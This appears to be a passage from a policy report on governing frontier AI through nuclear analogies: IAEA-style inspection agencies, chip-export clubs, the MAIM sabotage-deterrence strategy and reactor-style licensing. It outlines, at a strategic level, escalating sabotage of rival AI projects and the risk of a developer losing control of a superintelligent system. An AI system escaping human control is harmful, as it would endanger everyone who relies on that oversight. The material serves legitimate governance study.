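A country with no frontier developer has little reason to join a body that only imposes restrictions. The IAEA's founders dealt with a similar problem by offering help with civilian nuclear technology alongside the inspections, an idea from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency on the same model in 2021. It would promote beneficial uses of AI while discouraging its use as a weapon and containing other harms. Harry Law and Lewis Ho later wrote an article on whether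 the IAEA's dual mandate could be a model for AI.

Cullen O'Keefe borrowed Eisenhower's phrase more directly for his 2024 "Chips for Peace" plan. As Hatz summarises it, participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI broadly, and together withhold essential inputs from states that stay out. The last commitment is important because the benefits alone may not tempt many states to join. In 1957 a poor country that wanted a research reactor had few places to get one. Today anyone with an internet connection can use a capable AI model, and companies give some models' weights away. An agency therefore has to offer something that members cannot easily get elsewhere.

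Belfield's proposed agency would also have a double mandate, one part covering research, access and benefit-sharing and the other covering safeguards. He names access to advanced chips as a key incentive for countries to take part in all the institutions he proposes. Chip access is a stronger inducement than technical assistance, but it is also closer to a threat, because exporters would cut off countries that decline.

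### Designs that compete under one name

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" may have quite different bodies in mind. Lewis Ho and colleagues separated four of them in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), and identified difficulties with each:

| Body | What it would do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Gather experts to establish what is known about the risks and opportunities, as the UN's climate panel does | Little research to draw on; political pressure on the experts |
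| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set international standards, help governments apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance | Persuading states to take part; keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI through a public-private partnership and spread access to it | Getting the benefits to those who need them without spreading dangerous technology |
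| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the compute and models they need to work on safety | Drawing researchers away from the companies; getting access to the companies' models |

Only the Advanced AI Governance Organisation resembles an inspectorate. A government that would never admit inspectors might still support the commission, and a similar body now exists, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with independent oversight, which does not exist.

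Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the literature in 2023 and found seven models for international AI institutions. Such institutions could build scientific consensus, build political consensus and norms, coordinate national policies, enforce standards or restrictions, respond to emergencies, carry out joint research, or distribute benefits and access. The IAEA does several of these jobs. Its inspectors check compliance, its technical staff help members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power, and its emergency centre coordinates help after nuclear accidents. Anyone who proposes to copy the IAEA should therefore say which of these jobs the new agency would do.

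In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than inspect companies. Its staff would check whether a country has adequate rules and a regulator that applies them, and the national regulator would deal with the companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits how governments oversee their airlines. Member states could refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries chips.

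Certification should be easier for governments to accept, because no foreigner needs to look at a company's code or weights. But it relies on the national regulator being honest, and a regulator is unlikely to report a secret project run by its own government. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to military laboratories.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Jordan and Robert Trager call their main model for technologies with military uses "NPT+", meaning nonproliferation plus norms of use. The nuclear precedent is the NPT plus an unwritten custom of not using nuclear weapons in war, which has held since 1945. An AI version would keep the most dangerous systems from spreading and set expectations about how their holders may use them. The three consider NPT+ the only multilateral arrangement with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technology.

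They are not satisfied with nonproliferation, however, because it leaves a club of advanced states in charge. Hatz cites them on the risk that such a club deepens global inequality. They therefore also revive the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's idea that an international body should control the dangerous technology. They acknowledge that this would require states to give up much of their sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

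Belfield combines parts of these models into four institutions that build on one another:

- *Domestic regulation.* Each government requires its companies to report frontier training runs, secure them, and submit to tests.
- *An International AI Agency.* Its staff harmonise the domestic rules and monitor whether countries apply them.
- *A Secure Chips Agreement.* Only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards may import state-of-the-art chips.
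- *A US-led allied partnership.* Governments and companies train frontier models together at a few heavily guarded sites.

The sequence is sensible because each step can begin before the next is agreed. Belfield thinks that "the first steps have already been taken", and that the whole process may take years or decades. He wrote in 2024, and one of those steps has since been reversed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, which had required American companies to report very large training runs.

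### One training run, from declaration to Security Council

An invented example shows how Belfield's design might work and where the IAEA's procedures would have to fill gaps in it. Suppose Aster, a company in Ruritania, wants to train a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. This is three times the threshold Belfield describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, although the EU's AI Act sets its own at 10²⁵.

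Ruritania joined the agency to get chips. Its parliament passed a law on frontier AI, the agency certified the law and the regulator, and exporters then began shipping chips. The nearest nuclear parallel is the policy of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992, its members have generally sold reactors and nuclear fuel to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states only if those countries put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The group made an exception for India in 2008, which shows that exporters can relax such a rule for a country they favour.

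Before training starts, Aster notifies the Ruritanian regulator, submits an assessment of what the model might be able to do, and describes how it will protect the weights. In a stricter version of the scheme, it also has to wait for approval. RAND researchers have defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee. The regulator passes Aster's declaration to the agency.

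Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and gives the IAEA design information about its plants. IAEA inspectors compare this with what they find. An AI inspection system would also start from what governments report. But a training run is over in a few months, unlike a store of plutonium, so an inspector who arrives late has to reconstruct the run from records.

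Auditors check Aster's data centres through anonymised usage reports. Belfield also describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run, and the auditors learn nothing else about the work. Inspectors can later visit to check the chips for tampering and compare their findings with the reports. Trial inspections of this kind are the last of Belfield's five phases for the International AI Agency. Governments would first test frontier models, connect their AI safety institutes, agree on safeguards at summits and begin to monitor compliance.

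Suppose Aster then starts a second, much larger run at another site without declaring it. Some of the chips there do not respond. The Ruritanian regulator accepts the company's explanation that they were down for maintenance, perhaps because Aster is a large employer in Ruritania. The agency's inspectors want to inspect the site themselves.

Inspectors' access depends on which agreements a state has signed, and the state can object to particular inspectors. Under a standard IAEA agreement, routine inspections concentrate on declared material and the places that hold it. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, the Agency drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives them wider access to undeclared places in states that accept it. An AI agency would need these wider powers from the beginning, because it would be looking for undeclared data centres.

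If Ruritania refuses, the case goes to a board. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced country from each region not represented among those ten, usually thirteen in all. The General Conference, which includes all IAEA member states, elects the other 22. Each Board member has one vote and none has a veto. Most decisions need only a majority of those present and voting, so abstentions lower the number of votes required. In June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

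A similar board for AI would almost certainly include the United States and China, as the two most advanced countries, but neither they nor Ruritania could block a vote. If the board found Ruritania in breach, it would ask Ruritania to open the site and would report the matter to the Security Council. A binding resolution there needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

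The nuclear process is slow. Iranian dissidents revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose its first sanctions until December 2006, more than four years later. In between, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate a solution. According to Belfield, the most capable AI systems take months to train. On the Iranian timetable, Aster would have finished its model, sold it and replaced it before the Council acted.

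The chip agreement provides a much faster penalty in Belfield's design. If the agency withdraws Ruritania's certification, exporters enforce the decision by stopping chip shipments, without waiting for the Security Council. Aster keeps the chips it already has, so the penalty does not stop the run by itself. Belfield therefore proposes adding chip features that would help enforce the rules, once a chip registry and random audits are in place.

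### The agency in the politics of 2026

The proposal has moved from scholars and company founders to national leaders. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and access for independent evaluators, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

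Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb would also personally prefer an IAEA-like body inside the UN. But he wants to keep other options open so that people do not reject the body merely because of its UN connection, according to a Politico report cited in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take up the subject because he finds them more focused.

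The appeal is much vaguer than the scholarly designs. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal creates no agency, makes nothing binding and does not say what the thresholds are. Belfield discusses a further problem with capability thresholds. He agrees that regulating by capability would be more direct, but he prefers to start from compute because developers know it in advance, while they often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. An institution that convenes states once a model has crossed a capability threshold would therefore act after the model exists, and possibly after someone has stolen it. It could still coordinate a response, but it would be a poor way to prevent the model from being built.

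*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), published in TIME a few days before the appeal, argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief. Ahmet Üzümcü ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 2010 to 2018. The OPCW may be a better model than the IAEA in some respects, because its inspectors enter privately owned chemical plants and almost every major power, including the United States, Russia and China, is under the same ban on chemical weapons.

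Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, made a blunter demand. Tonga nominated A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon, on 17 August 2026, according to the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue with Ms. Ivonne A-Baki*. A month later she said that the world should regulate AI as it does nuclear weapons, in an interview reported in AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In the fuller Lithuanian version, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she warns that a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons, and insists that the United States and China must reach an agreement. She does not propose an agency or describe any inspections. Her demand is also ambiguous, because the NPT has different rules for nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states.

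Olara Otunnu, a Ugandan candidate for UN secretary-general, made a more specific but less ambitious proposal. He suggested a special body that would oversee the UN's own work on AI and might also create frameworks for safety and governance, according to TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*.

Of the candidates for UN Secretary-General, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, knew the most about inspections and was the least enthusiastic about an IAEA for AI. Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* reports that he said "the diffuse way in which models are developed" makes such an agency difficult, and that he proposed a platform for defining rules of behaviour together. His opinion deserves weight because he has spent years trying to get inspectors into places that governments want closed. Belfield would reply that only the frontier needs inspecting,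 and that very few companies can afford to work there. Grossi may be thinking of the thousands of groups that modify and release AI models, and Belfield of the handful that train the largest ones. Grossi's objection is strongest if the dangerous abilities soon become available in smaller or copied models, which an agency built around giant data centres would miss.

### Can one agency both promote and police?

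Critics of the double mandate object that an agency that promotes a technology has a reason to overlook its dangers. In 1974, Congress decided that the US Atomic Energy Commission should no longer both promote and regulate nuclear power, and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Peaceful assistance can also help a weapons programme directly. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

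Supporters can reply that without the IAEA's promotional work, fewer developing countries would have joined and inspectors would have less access. The conflict may also be easier to manage in AI. A country that acquires a reactor has the reactor and its fuel on its own soil. An AI agency could let members use a model over the internet while the weights remain on a guarded server, and could cut off anyone who misused it. Members that want independence from foreign technology would find this less attractive than owning the model, but the agency would not have to hand over the weights, which are the most dangerous part.

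Another answer is to give the jobs to different organisations, as Ho and colleagues do with the Frontier AI Collaborative and the Advanced AI Governance Organisation. This removes the conflict of interest but weakens the bargain, because a country could take the benefits from one body and ignore the other unless access to the benefits depends on passing the inspections. Belfield's chip agreement creates that kind of link. The most convincing arrangement would probably keep the inspectors separate from the staff who distribute benefits, but make the benefits conditional on the inspectors' findings.

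### Would the strongest countries exempt themselves?

Under the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states are exempt from compulsory inspection, and an AI agency could easily repeat this exemption. The countries with the leading developers would help write its rules, and three of the five countries that can veto sanctions, the United States, China and France, have important AI companies. Neither the United States nor China had signed Stubb and Støre's appeal when it was launched, and Hindustan Times lists Britain and France as absent too. An agency of the 20 countries that did sign would mostly inspect places where nobody trains frontier models.

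Belfield's chip penalty does not solve this. It would work against Ruritania, which has to import its chips, but it would do little against the United States, whose companies design most of them, and it would lose its effect over time on China, which is trying to make its own. His allied partnership could make matters worse. He argues that it would be more legitimate and less adversarial than projects run by Big Tech or by single states, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase. Beijing might well see an American-led project, backed by American-led export controls, as an attempt to keep China permanently behind. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not think it fair to lock in one nation's lead.

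The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best counterexample. It has no privileged class of members, and the United States and Russia both destroyed their declared stockpiles under international inspection. Its rule for suspected cheating is also unusually strong. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. A board with this rule would need a large majority to block an inspection of Ruritania, whereas a board with the IAEA's rules would need a majority to act against it.

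But great powers found ways to protect themselves here too. The American law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Chemical weapons were also of limited military value by the 1990s, so they were relatively easy to give up. Governments do not see frontier AI that way. The convention shows that great powers can accept equal rules, at least for a weapon they no longer value much.

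An agency that could not restrain the United States or China might still be worth having. It could keep dangerous work from moving to countries with weak rules, much as nuclear safeguards have restricted states outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. It could also have standards and trained inspectors ready in case the two powers later decided to accept them. This case is more modest than the one OpenAI's founders made. They wanted an international authority to cover every project above a set threshold, and the projects most likely to exceed it are in the United States and China, which have the least need to submit.

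### Is the process too slow?

The IAEA's Statute came into force about three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech, and another thirteen years passed before the NPT made safeguards mandatory for most states. AI developers might release several generations of models while diplomats were still negotiating an agency's founding treaty. Once established, the agency would also have trouble updating its standards if every member had to agree to each change.

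In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former chief of staff at the OECD replies that governments can move quickly when they want to. They created the International Energy Agency after the oil shock of the 1970s and founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. In both cases, the article argues, governments focused on the problem and on what a new body needed to do, and did not wait for the perfect institutional fit.

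Both bodies started with a small group of mostly rich countries that already cooperated, so they are better evidence for a club than for a universal agency. Neither had to search a rival's secret facilities. The Financial Action Task Force is still a useful precedent for certification. Its members assess how well countries control money laundering and publicly list those that fail, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them. An AI club could likewise start with countries willing to be assessed and use trade to put pressure on the rest.

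The same article also warns about quick agreements. In 2021 the OECD got countries to agree to a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, but President Trump withdrew the United States when he returned to office. If a chip agreement depended on American exporters, one president could withdraw the United States from that too.

The objection that an international agency would be too slow applies more to setting it up than to its daily work. The IAEA's Board can decide by majority, and an AI agency's technical staff could revise tests and thresholds under powers its members granted at the start. Belfield's plan reduces the initial delay by beginning with evaluations that national institutes can already carry out. But it introduces inspections last, and without them the agency would be another forum for discussion rather than an equivalent of the IAEA.

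## The case for deterrence and restricted access between rival states

An international agency can inspect only the states that admit its inspectors. Some strategists therefore look to two Cold War methods that can start working before rivals sign any agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other with threats, and the West tried to keep its best technology from the Soviets.

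### From mutual destruction to mutual sabotage

Under *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Each side keeps some weapons where the enemy cannot find them, especially on submarines. A first strike would be suicidal, so neither side has a reason to launch one. Cities also have to stay exposed, because a government that could shield its people might think it could strike first and survive. This is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972.

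Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed an AI counterpart, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that no great power would sit still while a rival built one for its own use. It would sabotage the project, by steps that grow more drastic:

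- Spies and hackers find out what the rival is building.
- Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the work, for example by degrading a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
- Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
- Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.

If every government expects rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, such a bid looks likely to end in the loss of a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat is credible because a state with sole control of superhuman AI scientists might invent weapons that neutralise everyone else's nuclear arsenal, and no rival could rely on its promise not to. The developer might also lose control of the system, which would endanger even its allies. They add that frontier projects are easy to attack because the data centres are too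 large and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

Governments may have reason to fear a rival's AI well before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) argues that AI, combined with space-based sensors, drones and hacked phones, can now track targets that survive by moving or hiding, including submarines and many missiles. MAD depends on these weapons.

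MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects whatever anyone recommends. They advise governments to tell each other which activities would provoke which response, to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people, and to let rivals see enough of their AI projects to avoid panic. They also advise against fortifying those projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation, much as the superpowers limited their missile defences.

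The second part of the strategy is nonproliferation, because threats against data centres would not deter terrorist groups, which have none. Governments would track advanced chips, guard model weights, and require safeguards that stop people from using models to help make weapons. The third part is competitiveness. The United States would use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and would make more chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cut off the supply.

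### Would the threat work?

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) threatens an attacker with a loss far greater than what it would lose by holding back. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) makes no such threat. A state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its AI project or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

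Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state, because that state would have to divert money from research to protection and might choose less provocative methods. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes a smaller claim, since slowing a project down is much less than deterring it.

Critics also ask what would provoke an attack. The Berkeley nonprofit MIRI accepts the plan's picture of the rivalry, but its *Refining MAIM* criticises the red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether the threats are credible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they did name a red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They add that a deterrent can be vague. American generals, for example, have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying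 the threshold, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

The example is weaker than it looks because a blackout is obvious to everyone, whereas a recursion would happen on computers inside a guarded building. People already use AI to help with AI research, so an outsider would find it hard to tell when humans had stopped contributing.

Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can estimate how many chips and data centres a rival has, but these numbers probably do not accurately predict what its models will be able to do. A government could therefore miss a breakthrough, or attack because of one that never happened. David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave a rival too little time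 to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if they could check each other's work.

Proponents of MAIM respond to the concern about false alarms by arguing that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but bad information does more harm when a government has prepared to attack based on it.

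Some critics reject the premise that one state could pull far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence and note that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Neither side can prove its case in advance, and a government might well act solely out of fear that a rival will pull far ahead.

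A state could also make its project harder to sabotage by spreading training over many sites or keeping copies of the weights elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think these protections would take a long time and make a developer much less competitive. They are probably right about training for now. But one copy of the weights would preserve a finished model, so a rival would have to sabotage the project early, when the evidence is weakest.

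The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran has no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do. China's own nuclear programme is a closer precedent. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites and raised the idea with the Soviet Union, but they did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. An attack can also deprive the attacker of information. Iran, for example, has kept inspectors out of the sites that the United States bombed.

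Rehman and his co-authors call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description fits the state that seeks total dominance, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence. They also admit that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' models. They expect MAIM to make such a war less likely by giving governments smaller steps to take first. This depends on the target recognising the first cyberattack as a warning.

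Other strategists draw different lessons from the Cold War. According to Hatz, Seth Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also favors resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, over threats of preventive war.

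Under mutual assured destruction, cities remained exposed to attack while submarines were hidden from it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in effect treat data centres like the cities, while Frelinger and Mueller treat them more like the submarines. Ensuring that both sides' data centres could survive an attack would reassure a rival that mainly fears being attacked, but alarm one that mainly fears what the other side is building.

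### The call for a Manhattan Project

A country could also try to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a new Manhattan Project to do this. The government would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating. The army ran the original Manhattan Project, so the commission's plan resembled it more in urgency and scale than in organisation.

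Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that the plan assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority. They think China would more likely respond with sabotage, and that a giant computing site would be easy to find. Secrecy would not solve this, since Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project. Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that security as tight as at Los Alamos would still let key ideas leak and leave rivals close behind.

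American officials have since invoked the Manhattan Project more readily than they have adopted the plan. The energy secretary spoke of "Manhattan Project 2", and in November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission uses federal data and supercomputers to speed up scientific research, a much more modest goal than reaching AGI before China.

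In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, the editors expect the race between the United States and China to intensify. According to Hatz, scholars tend to avoid calling it an "arms race" because most uses of AI are not weapons. Many prefer "technology race", which also covers competition for economic strength and prestige.

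### What a race does to safety

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe asked whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, built a mathematical model that gives an answer. Two states compete for a technology that could give either of them a decisive advantage, or cause a disaster that harms both. The main assumptions are:

- Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. After each round it has a fixed chance of moving up a level.
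- In each round a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. Stronger versions are more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster.
- A state that reaches level 3 wins with no risk of disaster, so patience can pay.
- A disaster costs each state 1. Losing costs *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the *enmity* between the two. Winning costs nothing.

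The most surprising result is that safety research can make a race more dangerous. This can happen when two rivals are tied at level 2 under the settings from one of the paper's charts. Enmity is 0.3, and each state has a 25% chance of reaching level 3 after a round. A state that tries the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a 45% chance of winning and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. The stronger version achieves nothing only 5% of the time, but suppose it at first causes a disaster 25% of the time. The state with the stronger version goes first, and if the versions are equal, chance decides. The other state gets a turn only if the first achieves nothing.

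If both use the weaker version, the risk of disaster in the first round is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 7.5%. Later rounds bring the total to about 9%. Now suppose researchers cut the stronger version's disaster risk from 25% to 20%.

| | Stronger version has a 25% disaster risk | Stronger version has a 20% disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each state's expected loss if both use the weaker version | 0.224 | 0.224 |
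| Expected loss for a state that switches alone to the stronger version | 0.264 | 0.214 |
| Version that both end up using | Weaker | Stronger |
| Total risk of disaster | About 9% | About 21% |

Before the research, switching to the stronger version would improve a state's chance of winning, but not by enough to justify the extra danger. After the research, the switch is just worth making, so both states make it. Each then expects to lose about 0.33, which is worse than when both held back. The researchers would have to cut the stronger version's risk to about 8% to make the race as safe as it was before they started.

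At 25%, both states might still use the stronger version if each expected the other to. Stafford and colleagues assume throughout that rivals settle on the safest outcome that neither would abandon alone, so their results are for the best case. Reducing enmity is a more dependable remedy. If *e* fell from 0.3 to 0.2 in this example, both states could wait for level 3 and the risk of disaster would be zero.

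In the model, the answer to Dafoe's question depends on how much the rivals fear losing and how capable the one behind is. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, but one that is only somewhat behind and hates to lose may cut corners on safety, and the race becomes safer once it catches up. Hatz describes the paper as a warning about closely matched competitors, which covers only half of its findings. Nonproliferation, in the sense of withholding technology from a rival, could therefore make the race safer if it puts the rival out of contention, but more dangerous if it leaves the rival desperate and still capable.

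Safety work can backfire even without a hostile rival. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, a simpler analysis of an AI laboratory's choices, riskier behaviour can cancel some or all of the benefit of safety research, or even outweigh it. This is not a reason to give up safety research, because once states are already willing to deploy their most powerful systems, making those systems safer reduces the total risk.

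The model leaves out companies, which do most frontier development today. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have since modelled a race to AGI among firms. UChicago Harris (2026) reports that, in their analysis, the best way to manage the risks may depend as much on economics as on technology.

### Chips for Peace

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech, Eisenhower proposed an international agency to put fissionable material to peaceful use, and he wanted the Soviet Union to take part. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, keeps the exchange of benefits for restraint but starts with the United States and its democratic allies, who contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The plan's three commitments would work as follows:

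- *Safety regulation.* Each member holds frontier AI to common standards that cover only global catastrophes. Regulators find the likely developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing, and models without dangerous abilities remain a matter for national law.
- *Benefit-sharing.* The countries that gain most from AI help those that would otherwise gain little. They might offer cheap access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash.
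- *Nonproliferation.* Members keep high-risk models, and the chips needed to make them, away from outsiders through export controls and strict security for model weights.

The commitments support one another because the benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls stop outsiders from building what members have agreed to restrict. An intergovernmental body would set the standards and send experts to check compliance, and members would also assess each other. A country that broke the rules could lose its access to frontier hardware and software.

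O'Keefe says the plan might at first look much like COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated limits on exports to the communist bloc. COCOM offered nothing in return to the countries it excluded, and some restricted goods still reached the bloc. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

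He acknowledges other weaknesses, including that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium and that China is trying to build its own chip industry. The plan also works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. An AI Manhattan Project would undermine that condition, because the American government would be regulating a programme on which it had staked its own security.

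### Who gets into the club?

Any plan of this kind divides countries into members and outsiders. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, describes the most restrictive version as a "strategy of control", which keeps cutting-edge AI within a small group of American allies. Critics object that such groups entrench inequality, and Hatz notes that the nuclear regime has faced the same complaint.

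In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers to control exports of advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy the chips at all. Most of the world fell in between, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, a NATO member. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

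Membership can also change with American diplomacy. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, and welcomes this as a diplomatic breakthrough. The withdrawn rule had put both countries in the middle group. A framework that admits new members is fairer than a closed one, but a country whose access depends on Washington's goodwill could lose it.

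O'Keefe accepts that many people in poorer countries think the IAEA's benefit programmes fell short of their promises. He wants recipients to help design the new benefits from the beginning, but warns that a country must not be able to leave the agreement and keep the chips or weights it has received. The benefits that best meet this condition, such as access to a model on someone else's servers, are also the easiest for the supplier to take back, so poorer members could gain a great deal from the plan and still depend on the club for all of it.

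## The case for licensing AI developers as nuclear plants are licensed

Researchers who favour domestic regulation, which needs no treaty or alliance, draw more on nuclear power stations than on nuclear weapons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), for example, treats civilian nuclear power as the industry that most directly parallels frontier AI, of the several it considers, and expressly leaves the arms race out of the comparison. Power stations appeal to these researchers as a model because the stations operate under *enforceable standards*, which are stated requirements that someone can check and that carry a penalty for breach.

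### How a plant gets and keeps its licence

In the United States, a company that wants to run a reactor applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a license. The burden is on the company to show that the plant will be safe. The application covers the design, the accidents the plant must be able to survive, staff training and emergency plans.

The NRC also has numerical goals, which it counts in *reactor-years*, one reactor running for one year:

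- *Core damage*, in which the fuel overheats badly, should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The building around the reactor may still keep the radioactive material in.
- *A large release* of radioactive material should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years. NRC (1998) describes this figure as one proposed for further study. The staff found that it would be stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve, and stopped work on it. For large releases that happen too early for people to evacuate, the NRC uses a guideline of one in 100,000.
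- *The risk of accidental death* for people living near a plant should rise by no more than 0.1%. Americans have about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so a reactor may add about 5 in 10 million.

The country has just under 100 reactors, so the first goal allows about one case of core damage per century.

Engineers estimate how often such rare events happen by multiplying the probabilities of more common ones. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail to start one time in 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore power in time one time in ten. This sequence would damage the core about once in 200,000 years. The engineers then add up the figures for every sequence they can think of. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Both major investigations of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island recommended using it more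 widely, and the NRC calls its study of five plants, published in 1991, a turning point.

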